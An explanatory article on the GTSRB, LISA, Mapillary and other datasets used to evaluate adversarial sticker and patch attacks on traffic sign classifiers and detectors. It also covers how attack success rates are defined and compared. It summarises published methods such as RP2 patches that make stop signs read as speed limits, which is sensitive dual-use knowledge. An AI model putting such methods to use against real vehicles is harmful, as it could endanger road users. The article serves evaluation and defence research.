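# GTSRB, LISA and Mapillary as Test Data for Attacks on Traffic Sign Recognition

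## What does a sign recognizer do, and how is an attack on it scored?

Traffic sign recognition lets a vehicle read road signs in images from a forward-facing camera. The first cars to have it, around 2008, could read only round speed limit signs. Later systems added other types, and carmakers now use them to show the driver the current speed limit, support speed assistance and, in some models, stop the car at a stop sign. Almost all current systems use deep neural networks, programs that learn from many labelled images to tell signs apart.

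These networks make mistakes that a person would not make. In 2017 researchers began to show that someone with a printer and some stickers can alter a stop sign so that a network reports a speed limit, although any driver would still see a stop sign. Pavlitska, Lambing and Zöllner (2023), in *Adversarial Attacks on Traffic Sign Recognition*, a survey of this work, give two reasons why signs attract it. Printed signs make a real-world test easy, and only a camera can read a sign, so a second sensor such as a laser scanner cannot correct the error. (A digital map can supply a speed limit, though, so the camera is not always the car's only source.)

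Most published attack success rates come from two collections of small sign images, the German GTSRB and the American LISA. Some later studies used full street photographs, including those from the Chinese collection TT100K and from Mapillary, a platform for street-level pictures. What we can conclude about a real road from any of these success rates depends on which part of the recognizer the data can test and on what the researchers counted as a success.

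### Finding a sign and naming it

A sign recognition system must first find the sign in a street image and then name its type. A sign classifier does only the second step. It receives an image of one sign and returns a type. A sign detector does both steps. It receives the whole street image and returns a type and a bounding box (a rectangle around the sign) for each sign it finds.

Detectors differ in how they combine the two steps. Faster R-CNN and YOLO are both common designs. Faster R-CNN proposes boxes that might contain an object, then classifies the content of each. YOLO divides the image into a grid and predicts boxes and labels for each cell, using features from a large part of the image. *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (Lu, Sibai and colleagues, 2017) points out that pixels outside a box can therefore influence what YOLO predicts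 is inside it. A classifier's input doesn't include these surroundings.

A crop is a small rectangle cut out around one sign, which researchers usually resize to 32×32 pixels for a classifier. A dataset of crops can test only the naming step, because the sign has already been found. *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on Traffic Sign Classifiers beyond Standard Baselines* (Pavlitska, Müller and Zöllner, 2024) puts GTSRB and LISA in this category because their images are typically labeled only with the sign's type. This is true of the cropped version of LISA common in attack studies. The original LISA has much larger images, and the 2023 survey by Pavlitska and colleagues lists it as suitable for detection too.

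A detector may miss a sign altogether or report one where there is none. A test on crops cannot reveal either error, because the classifier must assign every crop to one of its sign types. *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (2018) introduced an attack for each error. In the "disappearance attack", posters and stickers kept the YOLO v2 detector from finding the target object at distances of up to 30 feet. In the "creation attack", stickers made the detector report objects that did not exist, though the researchers called those results preliminary.

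Lu and colleagues concluded from this difference that no application needs to classify tightly cropped road signs, so an attack on a sign classifier is no particular threat in itself. This goes slightly too far because a classifier can serve as the second stage of a detector, an exception they allow for. A result on crops is then evidence about that second stage, provided the first stage produces boxes that resemble the test crops.

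### What the attacker changes, knows and wants

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered to make a network err. Given an image *x* of true type *y* and a classifier *f*, the attacker looks for an altered image *x′*, close to *x*, for which *f(x′)* is no longer *y*. The early attacks changed every pixel of a digital image by an amount too small to see. This does not work on a street. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) note in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* that an attacker cannot repaint the background behind a sign, and that a camera may fail to register very faint changes.

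An adversarial patch avoids both problems. It is a printed or digitally inserted pattern that covers only part of the scene and may be plainly visible. The attacker computes the pattern to cause a recognition error. *Adversarial Patch* (Brown et al., 2017) introduced the idea with patches that worked in any scene. A printed sticker laid on a table made the classifier report a toaster with 99% confidence. In attacks on traffic signs, the patch usually sits on the face of the sign.

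An attacker with white-box access has the network's architecture and learned weights, and can calculate how a change in each pixel would shift the output. With black-box access, the attacker sees only the network's answers. One way to work with so little information is to train a substitute on the network's answers to many images, attack the substitute, and hope that the same pattern also works on the original. Eykholt and colleagues chose the white-box setting, partly because an attacker might reconstruct a close copy of a car's model, and partly because anyone who designs a defence should know what the strongest attacker can do. An attacker without white-box access should expect to do worse than their results.

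Attacks also differ in their goal. An untargeted attack succeeds if the network gives any wrong answer, while a targeted attack succeeds only if the network gives one particular wrong answer, such as "speed limit 45" for a stop sign. The same results can score very differently under these two definitions. Eykholt and colleagues attacked a right-turn sign, aiming to have it classified as a stop sign, and photographed it from 15 positions. The classifier labeled it a stop sign in 11 of the photographs, a targeted success rate of 73.33%, and a yield sign or an added-lane sign in the other four. All 15 answers were wrong, so the untargeted success rate is 100%.

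Attacks also differ in how many signs one pattern must work on. In a per-instance attack, the attacker computes a separate pattern for each image, while in a per-class attack one pattern must work on all signs of a type. In *REAP*, a benchmark that renders patches onto photographed signs, Hingun, Sitawarin and colleagues (2022) use the per-class attack by default and compute each patch from a handful of images kept out of the test. They consider this threat more realistic and more alarming, because one sticker design would work on every stop sign in a country. The per-instance attack assumes that the attacker knows in advance exactly how the patch will appear in the camera image, which nobody on a street can know, but it is useful as an upper bound on what the other attacks could achieve.

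The usual reference attack is robust physical perturbations (RP2), by Eykholt and colleagues. RP2 searches for one pattern that pushes the classifier towards the attacker's chosen sign type across many views of the same sign. These views include real photographs from various distances and angles, as well as computer-altered copies. A mask keeps the pattern on selected parts of the sign, and a penalty favours colours that a printer can reproduce. The attacker then prints the pattern and sticks it on the sign. When black and white stickers were placed on a real stop sign, the classifier classified the sign as "speed limit 45" in every laboratory photograph and in 84.8% of the frames filmed from a moving car.

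The two small networks that Eykholt's group built for these tests, LISA-CNN and GTSRB-CNN, became standard targets for later attacks.

### Counting successes against a classifier

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of test signs on which the attack works. Researchers disagree about which signs belong in the count. For targeted attacks, the 2024 study by Pavlitska and colleagues uses the simplest version:

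targeted ASR = signs read as the attacker's chosen type ÷ all attacked signs tested

This formula does not account for how the classifier labels the same signs without the attack. A stop sign that the classifier already labeled as a speed limit sign would count as a success, although the attack changed nothing. Conversely, a classifier that labels every stop sign as a yield sign, attacked or not, would have an ASR of 0 against a speed-limit attack. Pavlitska and colleagues warn that an ASR of 0 is compatible with an accuracy of 0. The first problem did not arise in their filmed tests, because no model labeled the unaltered stop sign as the target type.

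Eykholt and colleagues had already used a stricter count, which includes a photograph only if the classifier reads the unaltered sign correctly from the same distance and angle. This ensures that the error comes from the stickers and not from poor light or a steep angle. Both conventions remain in use. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) calculates the ASR only over samples that the model classified correctly before the attack, for the same reason. *The Outline of Deception* (2025), on stickers along the edges of traffic signs, calculates it over all attacked images.

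The "signs" counted in these formulas can be different signs or repeated images of the same one, so a percentage alone doesn't show how many signs were tested. The 100% that Eykholt's group report for their stickers in the laboratory comes from one stop sign in 15 positions, and the 84.8% comes from frames of a video. Hingun and colleagues use more than 14,000 different signs.

### Counting successes against a detector

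A detector can go wrong in more ways, so its scores need more definitions. *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (2025), a survey of attacks on computer vision, lists separate metrics for detectors. Scoring first requires a rule for when a detector has found a sign. Researchers compare the predicted box with the true one and divide the area they share by the total area they cover. This ratio, the intersection over union, is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for boxes that do not touch. A detection commonly counts if the ratio is at least 0.5. A box of the right size that is shifted left by a third of its width just passes.

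A detector also gives each box a confidence score, and a box counts as a detection only if its score reaches a chosen threshold. Hingun and colleagues choose the threshold that best balances missed signs against false alarms on signs without patches, and they keep it for the attack.

With both thresholds in place, the false negative rate (FNR) is the share of all signs in the test that the detector misses or assigns to the wrong type:

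FNR = signs missed or misread ÷ all signs

Every detector has an FNR without any attack, since some signs are tiny, dark or half hidden. The ASR in REAP leaves those signs out:

ASR = signs detected before the patch and lost or misread after it ÷ signs detected before the patch

"Detected" here means the recognizer found the sign and identified its type correctly. The attack is untargeted, so it succeeds if the recognizer either misses the sign or mistakes it for another type.

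Mean average precision (mAP) does not depend on a single confidence threshold. For each sign type, one ranks all the predicted boxes by confidence and works down the list, noting at each point the share of boxes so far that are correct (precision) and the share of real signs found so far (recall). Average precision is the area under the curve of precision against recall, and mAP is its mean over all sign types. Hingun and colleagues also average over several overlap thresholds. A successful attack lowers mAP and raises FNR and ASR.

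mAP penalizes loose boxes and false alarms as well as missed signs, so it is not the share of signs that the detector gets right. This is why the Faster R-CNN detector has an mAP of 72.9% on REAP's unpatched signs even though its FNR is only 4.3%. An attack that makes the detector report signs where there are none would therefore lower mAP without changing FNR or ASR.

### One test, several percentages

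Suppose a test contains 100 signs. Without a patch, the detector finds and correctly reads 80 of them. With the patch, it still correctly reads 50 of those 80, and it misreads 12 of the other 30 as the type the attacker intended. It also still fails on the 20 signs it failed on without the patch, and it reads none of them as the attacker's intended type.

| Score | Signs counted | Divided by | Result |
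|---|---|---|---|
| FNR without the patch | 20 missed or misread | 100 | 20% |
| FNR with the patch | 50 missed or misread | 100 | 50% |
| ASR as in REAP | 30 newly lost | 80 | 37.5% |
| Targeted ASR over all signs | 12 read as the chosen type | 100 | 12% |

All four figures are correct, but a reader who compared the 50% in one paper with the 37.5% in another would wrongly conclude that the first attack was stronger, even though both figures describe the same attack on the same signs. The FNR includes both the detector's ordinary failures and those caused by the patch, while the ASR measures only the latter. An FNR of 50% under attack could come from a detector that read all 100 signs before the patch was added and then lost half of them (an ASR of 50%), or from a poor detector that read 55 and then lost five (an ASR of about 9%).

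One can convert between the two only with the FNR from before the attack:

FNR with patch = FNR without patch + (1 − FNR without patch) × ASR − share of signs that become readable

In the example this gives 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.375 − 0 = 0.50. The formula also comes close to a real result. On the version of REAP that groups signs by shape and size, Hingun and colleagues report that Faster R-CNN has an FNR of 20.2% without a patch, and an FNR of 50.5% and an ASR of 39.2% with a small one. Without its last term, the formula would predict an FNR of 51.5% with the patch. The gap may come partly from signs that the patch made readable, and partly from averaging the figures over sign types, because the formula holds only roughly for such averages.

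The last term is usually small, but it can outweigh all the others. One detector that Hingun and colleagues had trained on patched signs recognized signs better with the patch than without it. Its FNR fell from 6.1% to 1.1% when they added the patch, and the ASR was 0.1%.

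## What do GTSRB and LISA contain?

GTSRB appeared in 2011 and LISA in 2012, about five years before researchers began to attack sign recognition. GTSRB was made for a fair contest between sign classifiers, and LISA was made to provide American street footage for work on sign detectors. GTSRB was first released as the small sign images that attack studies use, while LISA was first released as whole street scenes.

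### GTSRB, a contest in naming signs

Around 2010 most research groups tested their sign recognizers on private images, so nobody could tell whose worked best. In response, Stallkamp, Schlipsing and colleagues organized the competition that gave GTSRB its name, which they describe in *The German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark* (2011). The competition was part of IJCNN 2011, a neural network conference, and drew more than 20 teams. The teams received training images seven weeks before the first round, which ran online and gave them three days to identify the signs in a set of test images. That was long enough to label the test images by hand, so the organizers added a second round at the conference with new images.

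All the GTSRB images come from about 10 hours of video that the organizers filmed on German roads, in daytime, in March, October and November 2010. *Man vs. Computer* (Stallkamp, Schlipsing and colleagues, 2012) describes how they turned the video into a dataset. They first labelled 144,769 images of 2,416 physical signs of 70 types. Each physical sign had one track, a series of frames filmed as the car approached it. Tracks varied from about 5 to 250 images, because a sign stays in view longer when the car is moving slowly. The organizers discarded tracks with fewer than 30 images and types with fewer than nine tracks, then took 30 evenly spaced images from each remaining track. This left 51,840 images of 43 types, or 30 images each of 1,728 physical signs.

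GTSRB includes exactly 30 images of each sign for two reasons. Consecutive frames from a slow car are nearly identical, so without a limit, the stop signs, yield signs and low speed limits that drivers meet in slow traffic would have filled the dataset. But one image per sign would have been too few, because a sign looks coarse from far away and often blurred from close up, and the light and background change as the car approaches. The dataset therefore contains far fewer different signs than images, which matters for any claim about how much data a network has learned from.

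Each image shows one sign with a border around it of about 10%, and at least 5 pixels. The organizers left the border so that methods that look for edges could find the sign's outline. The sign may not be in the centre, particularly if it was close to the edge of the original camera frame. A separate file gives the exact box around each sign, so users can crop out the border, as the winning team did.

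Pavlitska and colleagues report in their 2023 survey that GTSRB images range from 15×15 to 250×250 pixels. The lower figure probably describes a sign without its border, because Stallkamp's group give 15×15 as the size of the smallest sign, and a five-pixel border on each side would make that image 25×25. The largest sign measures 222×193 pixels.

The organizers set aside 12,630 images, about a quarter of the total, as the official test set. They split the images at random but kept all images of each physical sign in the same set, so that a classifier could not train on one frame of a sign and be tested on the next. They also shuffled the test images so that nobody could infer a sign's type from neighbouring images in its track.

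People and machines both did very well on the test set. Stallkamp and colleagues divided the images among 32 volunteers, who named 98.84% of the signs correctly. Another person, the best of eight in a trial on 500 images, then classified all 12,630 and got 99.22% right. The winning entry, a committee of neural networks from the Swiss institute IDSIA, reached 99.46%. A single network by Pierre Sermanet and Yann LeCun reached 98.31%, and even a simple linear classifier reached 95.68%.

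The best person and the committee made different kinds of errors. Speed limit signs accounted for more than 70% of the person's mistakes, mostly because the digits were hard to read in small images. More than 15% of the committee's errors came from one physical sign, a diamond-shaped right-of-way sign whose yellow centre had vanished in overexposed frames. People hardly ever get that type wrong, because no other sign has its shape. So GTSRB already contained a case where ordinary sunlight made a network misclassify a sign that a person would recognize at once.

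Scores this high led researchers to see the naming of cropped signs as "largely solved", as *Detection of U.S. Traffic Signs* (Møgelmose, Liu and Trivedi, 2015) put it. The high accuracy is also useful in attack studies. When a classifier correctly classifies about 99% of unaltered signs, the overall untargeted success rate barely changes if one counts only those signs instead of all signs. However, GTSRB cannot test how well a system finds signs, and in 2012 its makers were still working on a separate dataset of full camera images for that purpose.

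### LISA, street scenes from California

LISA came out of a survey of sign detection. *Vision-Based Traffic Sign Detection and Analysis for Intelligent Driver Assistance Systems* (Møgelmose, Trivedi and Moeslund, 2012) compared 41 recent papers and found only two that dealt with US signs, both covering only speed limits. This was a serious gap because many American signs are harder to pick out from their surroundings. They are white rectangles with only text, whereas European signs mostly have a distinctive shape, a strongly coloured border or background, and a picture.

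Møgelmose's group found the existing public datasets inadequate. They considered GTSRB suitable for classification but not detection, since each image contains exactly one sign and little background. They also wanted video, because a car's camera records each sign many times as the car approaches, and a system that tracks the sign from frame to frame can discard a false alarm that appears only once. They therefore assembled their own dataset of American road scenes and named it LISA after their laboratory, the Laboratory for Intelligent and Safe Automobiles at the University of California, San Diego.

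LISA contains 7,855 annotations on 6,610 frames, covering 47 types of US sign. Each annotation is a labelled box around one sign, so the average frame has about 1.2 labelled signs. The frames come from several cameras and range from 640×480 to 1024×522 pixels. Some are in greyscale. The signs range from 6×6 to 167×168 pixels. Enlarging the smallest signs to the 32×32 input of a typical classifier turns each original pixel into about 28.

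Each LISA annotation also records whether the sign is partly hidden and whether it belongs to a side road. Møgelmose and colleagues thought researchers had neglected the problem of side-road signs. One of their frames shows two stop signs, and only the right-hand one applies to the driver, so a system that reads both correctly may still stop the car in the wrong place.

The laboratory promised video for every annotated sign in the original release, but three years later Møgelmose and colleagues still listed that video as not public. They partly filled this gap with an extension filmed in and around San Diego in the spring of 2014. It adds 6,094 annotations on 5,638 frames, all in colour, at 1280×960 pixels and from a single camera. It also includes video and a dedicated test set in which every frame has labels, so that researchers can test how well a system tracks a sign over time. Both the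 original release and the extension show mostly fine Californian weather, and the makers advise anyone interested in bad weather to look elsewhere.

The same paper tested two detection methods on the frames, and a 2015 workshop used LISA as the benchmark for its sign detection contest. Two years later, the first attack studies departed from this original purpose by using LISA as a set of crops.

| | GTSRB | LISA (original release) |
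|---|---|---|
| Year | 2011 | 2012 |
| Purpose | Comparing sign classifiers | Developing and testing detectors and trackers |
| Form of release | Images of single signs | Whole street frames with boxes around the signs |
| Place | Germany | Southern California |
| Sign types | 43 | 47 |
| Amount | 51,840 images, one sign in each | 7,855 labelled signs on 6,610 frames |
| Image size | Up to 250×250 pixels | 640×480 to 1024×522 pixels |
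| Smallest and largest sign | 15×15 and 222×193 pixels | 6×6 and 167×168 pixels |
| Colour | All in colour | Some in greyscale |
| Cameras | One model | Several |
| Official test set | 12,630 images | None |
| Usual attack target | GTSRB-CNN | LISA-CNN |

### From street scenes to crops

Labelled signs are easy to crop from LISA's frames because the release marks them with boxes and includes Python tools for cutting them out. Eykholt and colleagues needed crops for the two classifiers they attacked.

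Later groups often started from a ready-made set of cropped LISA images. The 2024 study by Pavlitska and colleagues uses one that Zhong and colleagues had prepared for an attack with shadows. It contains 6,834 images at 32×32 pixels and covers only the 16 most common sign types. This version of LISA resembles a smaller, American GTSRB, without the street scenes or the notes on side roads and hidden signs.

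Unlike GTSRB, the original LISA has no official test set, so each group divides the images for itself. Pavlitska's group used 80% for training and 20% for testing. Unless a group keeps all frames of each physical sign together, as GTSRB's organizers did, some test images will closely resemble training images, which may partly explain high accuracies on LISA crops.

### The two networks that everyone attacked

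Eykholt's group used a modest classifier for each dataset. LISA-CNN has three convolutional layers, which slide small filters across the image and measure how well each part matches, and one fully connected layer, which combines the results into a score for each sign type. They took the design from CleverHans, a software library for experiments with adversarial examples. They trained it on the 17 most common LISA sign types because the rarer ones had too few images, and it classified 91% of the test signs correctly.

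GTSRB-CNN has about 16.6 million parameters, compared with LISA-CNN's 0.74 million. It uses another programmer's public version of the design that Sermanet and LeCun entered in the 2011 competition. The final classifying step takes input from the earlier convolutional stages as well as the last, which is the only one an ordinary convolutional network uses for this step. This lets it use fine detail as well as overall shape.

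GTSRB-CNN classified 95.7% of its test signs correctly. This is almost the same as the linear classifier's score in the 2011 competition, and well below the 98.31% of Sermanet and LeCun's own network. The comparison is slightly unfair because Eykholt and colleagues had replaced the German stop signs in the training, validation and test sets with American ones from LISA. They wanted to test the attack on a real stop sign but had no German one.

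Replacing GTSRB's stop signs with LISA's changes the photographs more than the sign itself, since American and European stop signs look the same. But LISA's images come from other cameras, at lower resolution and sometimes in greyscale. Stop signs also became the only type in GTSRB-CNN's data with an American background, and a network could in principle identify them by such differences. GTSRB-CNN did not depend on LISA's cameras, because it also recognized 99.4% of 181 stop sign photographs the researchers took themselves.

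The swap also affects how to interpret an attack on GTSRB-CNN. Eykholt's group put stickers on an American stop sign to make the network classify it as a German 80 km/h speed limit sign. The attack succeeded in 12 of 15 positions (80%) and in 87.5% of the frames filmed from a moving car. A recognizer built for American roads could not make this error, because the German sign would not be one of its classes. The result shows that the method works on a second network with different training data, but this is not an error that a driver in either country should expect.

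Accuracy also varies between networks trained from the same design. When Pavlitska and colleagues retrained the LISA-CNN design on their 16 sign types, it reached 99.71%, compared with the original 91%. They used a different selection of types, a different division of the images and different training settings, and their paper does not separate the effects of these changes. Because "LISA-CNN" refers only to the design, two papers that attack it may be attacking networks with quite different accuracy.

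They then trained both designs on both datasets, along with six others, to see whether the usual targets were typical. The two designs were typical on unaltered signs, scoring 99.71% and 99.78% on LISA and 98.13% and 98.91% on GTSRB, all within about one and a half percentage points of the best network on the same data. The networks differed much more under attack. In a physical test, the researchers printed attacked stop signs, pinned them to a white wall and moved a camera towards them. Among the networks trained on LISA, the LISA-CNN design classified the sign as the attacker's chosen type in every counted frame. The GTSRB-CNN design did so in 52% of counted frames with an inconspicuous pattern and 61% with a conspicuous one. CNN-STN, a third design with built-in steps for straightening and zooming in on the sign, never did so.

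Each of these rates comes from one printed sign, and a targeted rate of zero does not prove that CNN-STN still classified the sign as "stop". Even so, the three networks' accuracy on unaltered signs differs by less than 0.2 percentage points, while their attack success rates differ by up to 100 points. LISA-CNN was also the easiest of the eight designs to attack in the group's digital tests, and general-purpose image networks were mostly harder. Many published success rates were therefore measured on an unusually vulnerable network, and its accuracy on unaltered signs does not reveal that vulnerability.

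### How many studies use the two datasets

The 2023 survey by Pavlitska and colleagues has a table of 19 attack studies and the data each one used. GTSRB appears in 13 studies and LISA in five. Four studies used both, so 14 used at least one of them. Three used TT100K, a set of Chinese street photographs, and three used COCO, a set of everyday photographs in which the stop sign is the only labeled traffic sign. Only one study, an attack with a translucent sticker on the camera lens, used Mapillary's sign dataset. It also used LISA, and although LISA was made for detection, it was the only one of the five LISA studies to attack detectors.

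The studies also reuse the same networks. Three of the 19 attacked LISA-CNN and GTSRB-CNN by name, including the study that introduced them, and three more attacked the design behind GTSRB-CNN. Pavlitska's group conclude that the field had mostly repeated the same models and experimental settings. Some of this repetition is reasonable because a new attack is easiest to compare with an old one on the same target, but a weakness of that target then affects every comparison.

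The habit has continued in studies from 2025 and 2026. *Adversarial Universal Stickers* (2025) looks for stickers that work on many kinds of sign but tests them only on LISA-CNN, justifying the choice by calling it the most common model for traffic sign recognition. That may be true of attack papers, but the paper offers no evidence that any carmaker uses such a network. *Snowball Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Classification* (2025) also attacks LISA-CNN, using altered signs from Google Street View. It points out that the network had not trained on such pictures, which makes the test images more independent than held-out LISA crops would be.

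Some recent authors seem to know LISA mainly through its cropped sign images. The snowball study describes its images as coming from "controlled settings", although they come from cars on ordinary Californian roads. *Evaluating the Impact of Adversarial Attacks on Traffic Sign Classification* (Tadessa, Iyangar and Chowdhury, 2025) says that LISA includes varied weather, but LISA's makers say it does not. The paper is unusual in keeping all 47 sign types, and its network classified only 84.93% of unaltered signs correctly. A simple attack that alters every pixel in one step cut this to 17.26% at the weakest setting tested.

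Other groups have used the same data with newer networks. *The Spectrum Strikes Back* (2026) tested two general-purpose networks trained on GTSRB, using photographs of a real stop sign with an infrared display in front of it, taken from 5 to 20 metres away. The attack's success rate never fell below 99.70% for one network but fell as low as 40.69% for the other, although both read the sign correctly in every photograph without the attack. *Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) proposes a defence and uses four modern networks, but still trains and tests them on GTSRB and 16 LISA sign types.

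*Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain* (2025) gives the best argument for using both datasets. It uses a European and an American dataset to avoid a bias towards the signs of one region, and it states that it tests the classifier in a system that finds signs in a separate first step. Crops are a reasonable choice for testing that classifier.

Studies that name the same dataset may not run the same test. *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (2026) uses only GTSRB, with 26,640 training images. These are probably the half of the data that the organizers published for the first round of the competition. The paper evaluates its defence on a random 2,000 images from the official test set.

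*Securing Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), a study of attacks that tamper with training images, used 31,367 GTSRB images for training and 7,842 for testing. These add up to 39,209, the size of the official training set, so the study seems to have split that set and not used the official test images. Its network classified 99.90% of unaltered signs correctly, more than the winning committee of 2011. If the set was split image by image, frames of the same physical sign appeared in both the training and test images, which made the test easier than the committee's.

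## What do Mapillary and other street-scene datasets contain?

Researchers need whole street photographs with the signs marked to test whether a system can find a sign. Mapillary, whose users upload such photographs from all over the world, has released two datasets that are easy to confuse. In the Mapillary Traffic Sign Dataset (MTSD), every sign in the fully labelled photographs has a box around it, and about a third of these signs are also labelled by type. Mapillary Vistas gives the exact outlines of signs but not their types.

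### MTSD: boxes and sign types

Mapillary released MTSD in 2019. *The Mapillary Traffic Sign Dataset for Detection and Classification* (Ertler, Mislej and colleagues, 2019) described a version with 100,000 photographs and 313 sign types. By the final version of the paper, in 2020, the dataset had grown to 105,830 photographs and 400 types. Later papers cite both versions, so the dataset's size seems to vary from paper to paper.

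About half of the photographs (52,453) are fully annotated, meaning that people drew a box around every sign above a minimum size. The other 53,377 are partially annotated, meaning that a program labelled some of the signs and left the rest unlabelled.

The researchers chose MTSD's fully annotated photographs to cover the world evenly, aiming for 20% each from North America, Europe and Asia, 15% each from South America and Oceania, and 10% from Africa. They drew on both towns and countryside within each country, and kept the photographs far apart so that the same sign would not appear twice. The cameras come from more than 200 manufacturers, and the images range from 1 to more than 16 megapixels. Some show rain, snow, fog or night, unlike GTSRB's daytime images from one camera model. However, the researchers favoured photographs in which Mapillary's detector had found a sign, so scenes where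 every sign is hard to detect are probably rarer in MTSD than on real roads.

Fifteen trained annotators worked in three steps. They first rejected unusable photographs, then corrected the boxes that Mapillary's detector had drawn and added boxes for missing signs whose shorter side was more than 10 pixels. In the supplement to their paper, Ertler and colleagues report that 52% of the boxes began as automatic detections and that annotators added between two and three new ones per photograph. Without the added boxes, the dataset would have lacked about half its signs, presumably those that are harder to detect.

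In the third step, the annotators named each sign's type. There is no worldwide catalogue of traffic signs, so they matched each sign to one of thousands of drawings from Wikimedia Commons. A small neural network sorted the drawings by similarity to the photographed sign so that the annotators didn't have to scroll through the whole list.

A second annotator rechecked 5,000 photographs containing 26,000 signs. Only 0.5% of the boxes needed correction, and 0.89% of the signs had been missed, most of them very small. Another 2.45% of the boxes did not contain a real sign, though the annotators who named the types could still remove these. All three figures describe the boxes, so they do not measure how often a sign was assigned the wrong type.

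Only about 88,000 (34%) of the 257,541 boxed signs in MTSD have one of the 400 types. In the 2019 version, which had almost the same boxes, trained annotators marked 85,122 signs, about a third, as ambiguous because they were too small, too blurred or too hidden to classify. A driver would often be able to read such a sign a few seconds after the moment in the photograph. The other signs without a type included direction signs, information boards and signs outside the list of types. Every GTSRB image has a type, so a test on GTSRB never includes signs like these.

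The types depend on appearance as well as meaning, so in the 2019 version, signs with the same meaning but clearly different designs belong to different types. This suits a per-class attack, because the patch only has to work on signs that look alike. The number of examples per type varies widely. The Chinese dataset TT100K has about 45 types with at least 100 examples. Ertler and colleagues say that MTSD has about three times as many, which makes roughly 135 of its 400 types.

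Sign sizes also vary widely. The researchers grouped signs by size, doubling the range at each step (16 to 32 pixels across, 32 to 64, and so on), and found similar numbers in each group up to 256 pixels. Small signs are therefore common, as they are in images from a car's camera, which first records every sign from far away.

### Labels for the second half of MTSD

The partially annotated photographs show signs from the training set again, from other positions. For each training photograph, a program collected nearby Mapillary photographs, calculated where each camera had stood, and used this to estimate where each sign stood. If a detector had found a sign in a nearby photograph at the same place as a sign labeled by an annotator, the program gave the detected sign the same type.

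Training a classifier with these extra labels raised its mean accuracy per type by 0.6 percentage points overall, and by 1 to 4 points for the rarest types. But the photographs are unsuitable for testing a detector, because correctly detecting an unlabelled sign would look like a false alarm. The labels of the 10,544 official test photographs are also secret. That leaves 41,909 photographs for measuring an attack with MTSD's own complete labels.

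### How well detectors do on MTSD without an attack

Ertler and colleagues first tested how well a Faster R-CNN detector could find signs without classifying them. Its average precision was 88.4% when the longer side of each image was at most 4,000 pixels, but fell to 81.7% when they shrank the images to at most 2,048 pixels. Most of this loss came from signs smaller than 32×32 pixels, for which average precision fell from 73.9% to 56.3%. It rose slightly for the largest signs. Two studies that use the same detector and photographs at different image sizes can therefore have quite different numbers of missed signs before any attack.

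The second task was to find each sign and name its type. A detector that did both in one step performed poorly in preliminary trials, so the researchers cut out each box that the detector found, resized it to 40×40 pixels and passed it to a separate small classifier. This system reached an mAP of 81.8% over the 400 types, not counting signs without a type. The small classifier fits the exception that Lu and colleagues allow for classifiers of crops inside a full system. Unlike the classifiers in most GTSRB studies, it can also label a crop as containing no sign, or a sign outside the known types.

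### Mapillary Vistas: outlines without types

Vistas is older and contains fewer photographs. *The Mapillary Vistas Dataset for Semantic Understanding of Street Scenes* (Neuhold, Ollmann and colleagues, 2017) describes 25,000 images in which annotators drew polygons around everything from sky and road to benches and mailboxes. Only two of the 66 categories are for traffic signs, one for their faces and one for their backs, so a stop sign and a speed limit sign seen from the front have the same label.

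The 69 Vistas annotators took an average of 94 minutes to outline the whole scene in each photograph, including a check by a colleague. For MTSD, the reported averages were 2.4 minutes to box the signs in a photograph and 19.6 seconds to name each sign, which works out to about four minutes per photograph. The times are not directly comparable because the Vistas annotators outlined far more than signs, but the difference may help explain why Mapillary did not provide outlines for MTSD too.

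A second annotation company checked samples of the outlines. An outline passed only if at least 97% of the pixels inside it belonged to the object and it covered at least 97% of the object. This standard is strict for small signs, because moving one edge of a square sign 30 pixels wide by a single pixel changes the area by more than 3%. The paper describes a 99% pass rate as a target and a rule for when to stop checking, but does not report a measured error rate.

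Every photograph in Vistas has at least 1920×1080 pixels, and some have more than 22 megapixels. About 90% of the dataset's images come from roads and sidewalks in urban areas. Neuhold's group included bad weather and night scenes but removed panoramas and images with strong motion blur, major windshield reflections or a large part of the car in view, so a camera behind a dirty windshield would produce worse images than those in Vistas.

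Mapillary's *Upgrading to Vistas 2.0* (2021) announced new labels for the same photographs, with 124 categories instead of 66 and a rough record of which objects are in front of which. However, Hingun and colleagues, who used the 124 categories for REAP, report that the labels group all traffic signs under one class.

### Why a patch benchmark needs both outlines and types

To test how a sticker on a photographed stop sign would affect a detector, a researcher must scale and tilt the sticker so that it looks attached to the sign. A bounding box shows only how far the sign extends in each direction, so a box 40 pixels wide and 50 pixels high could contain a narrow sign seen from the front or a wider one seen at an angle. An outline shows the sign's edges and usually its corners, which the researcher can use to calculate how the surface is turned.

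The sign's type gives its true shape, which is needed to calculate the tilt from the outline, and suggests its real size. In a per-class attack, the type also determines which patch belongs on the sign. Researchers also need the type to count the signs that a detector misreads, though they can count missed signs without it.

MTSD labels signs with their types and bounding boxes, while Vistas outlines them without giving their types. Outlines are easy to convert to boxes, as Ertler and colleagues did to test their detector on Vistas, but an outline can't be recovered from a box alone. Hingun's group therefore started with Vistas and added the missing types.

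### The German, Chinese and general alternatives

GTSDB is the full-image dataset that GTSRB's makers were preparing in 2012. *Detection of Traffic Signs in Real-World Images* (Houben, Stallkamp and colleagues, 2013) presents its 900 images, taken on drives around Bochum, Germany. They contain 1,206 signs, each 16 to 128 pixels along its longer side. Like GTSRB, GTSDB was used in a public contest, where detectors had to find signs in three broad categories: prohibitory, danger and mandatory. The labels also give each sign's exact type, so GTSDB can test a full recognizer. However, its official test set has only 300 images with 360 signs, so most types have few examples.

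The Chinese dataset Tsinghua-Tencent 100K (TT100K) is much larger. Its 100,000 images come from Tencent Street View panoramas (Zhu, Liang and colleagues, 2016, *Traffic-Sign Detection and Classification in the Wild*). Only about 10,000 of them contain signs, so the total is misleading for attack research, though the rest are useful for testing whether a detector reports signs where there are none. The original labels cover 221 types, but only 45 of these have more than 100 examples. Zhu and colleagues later published a second set of labels, dated 2021, with more types.

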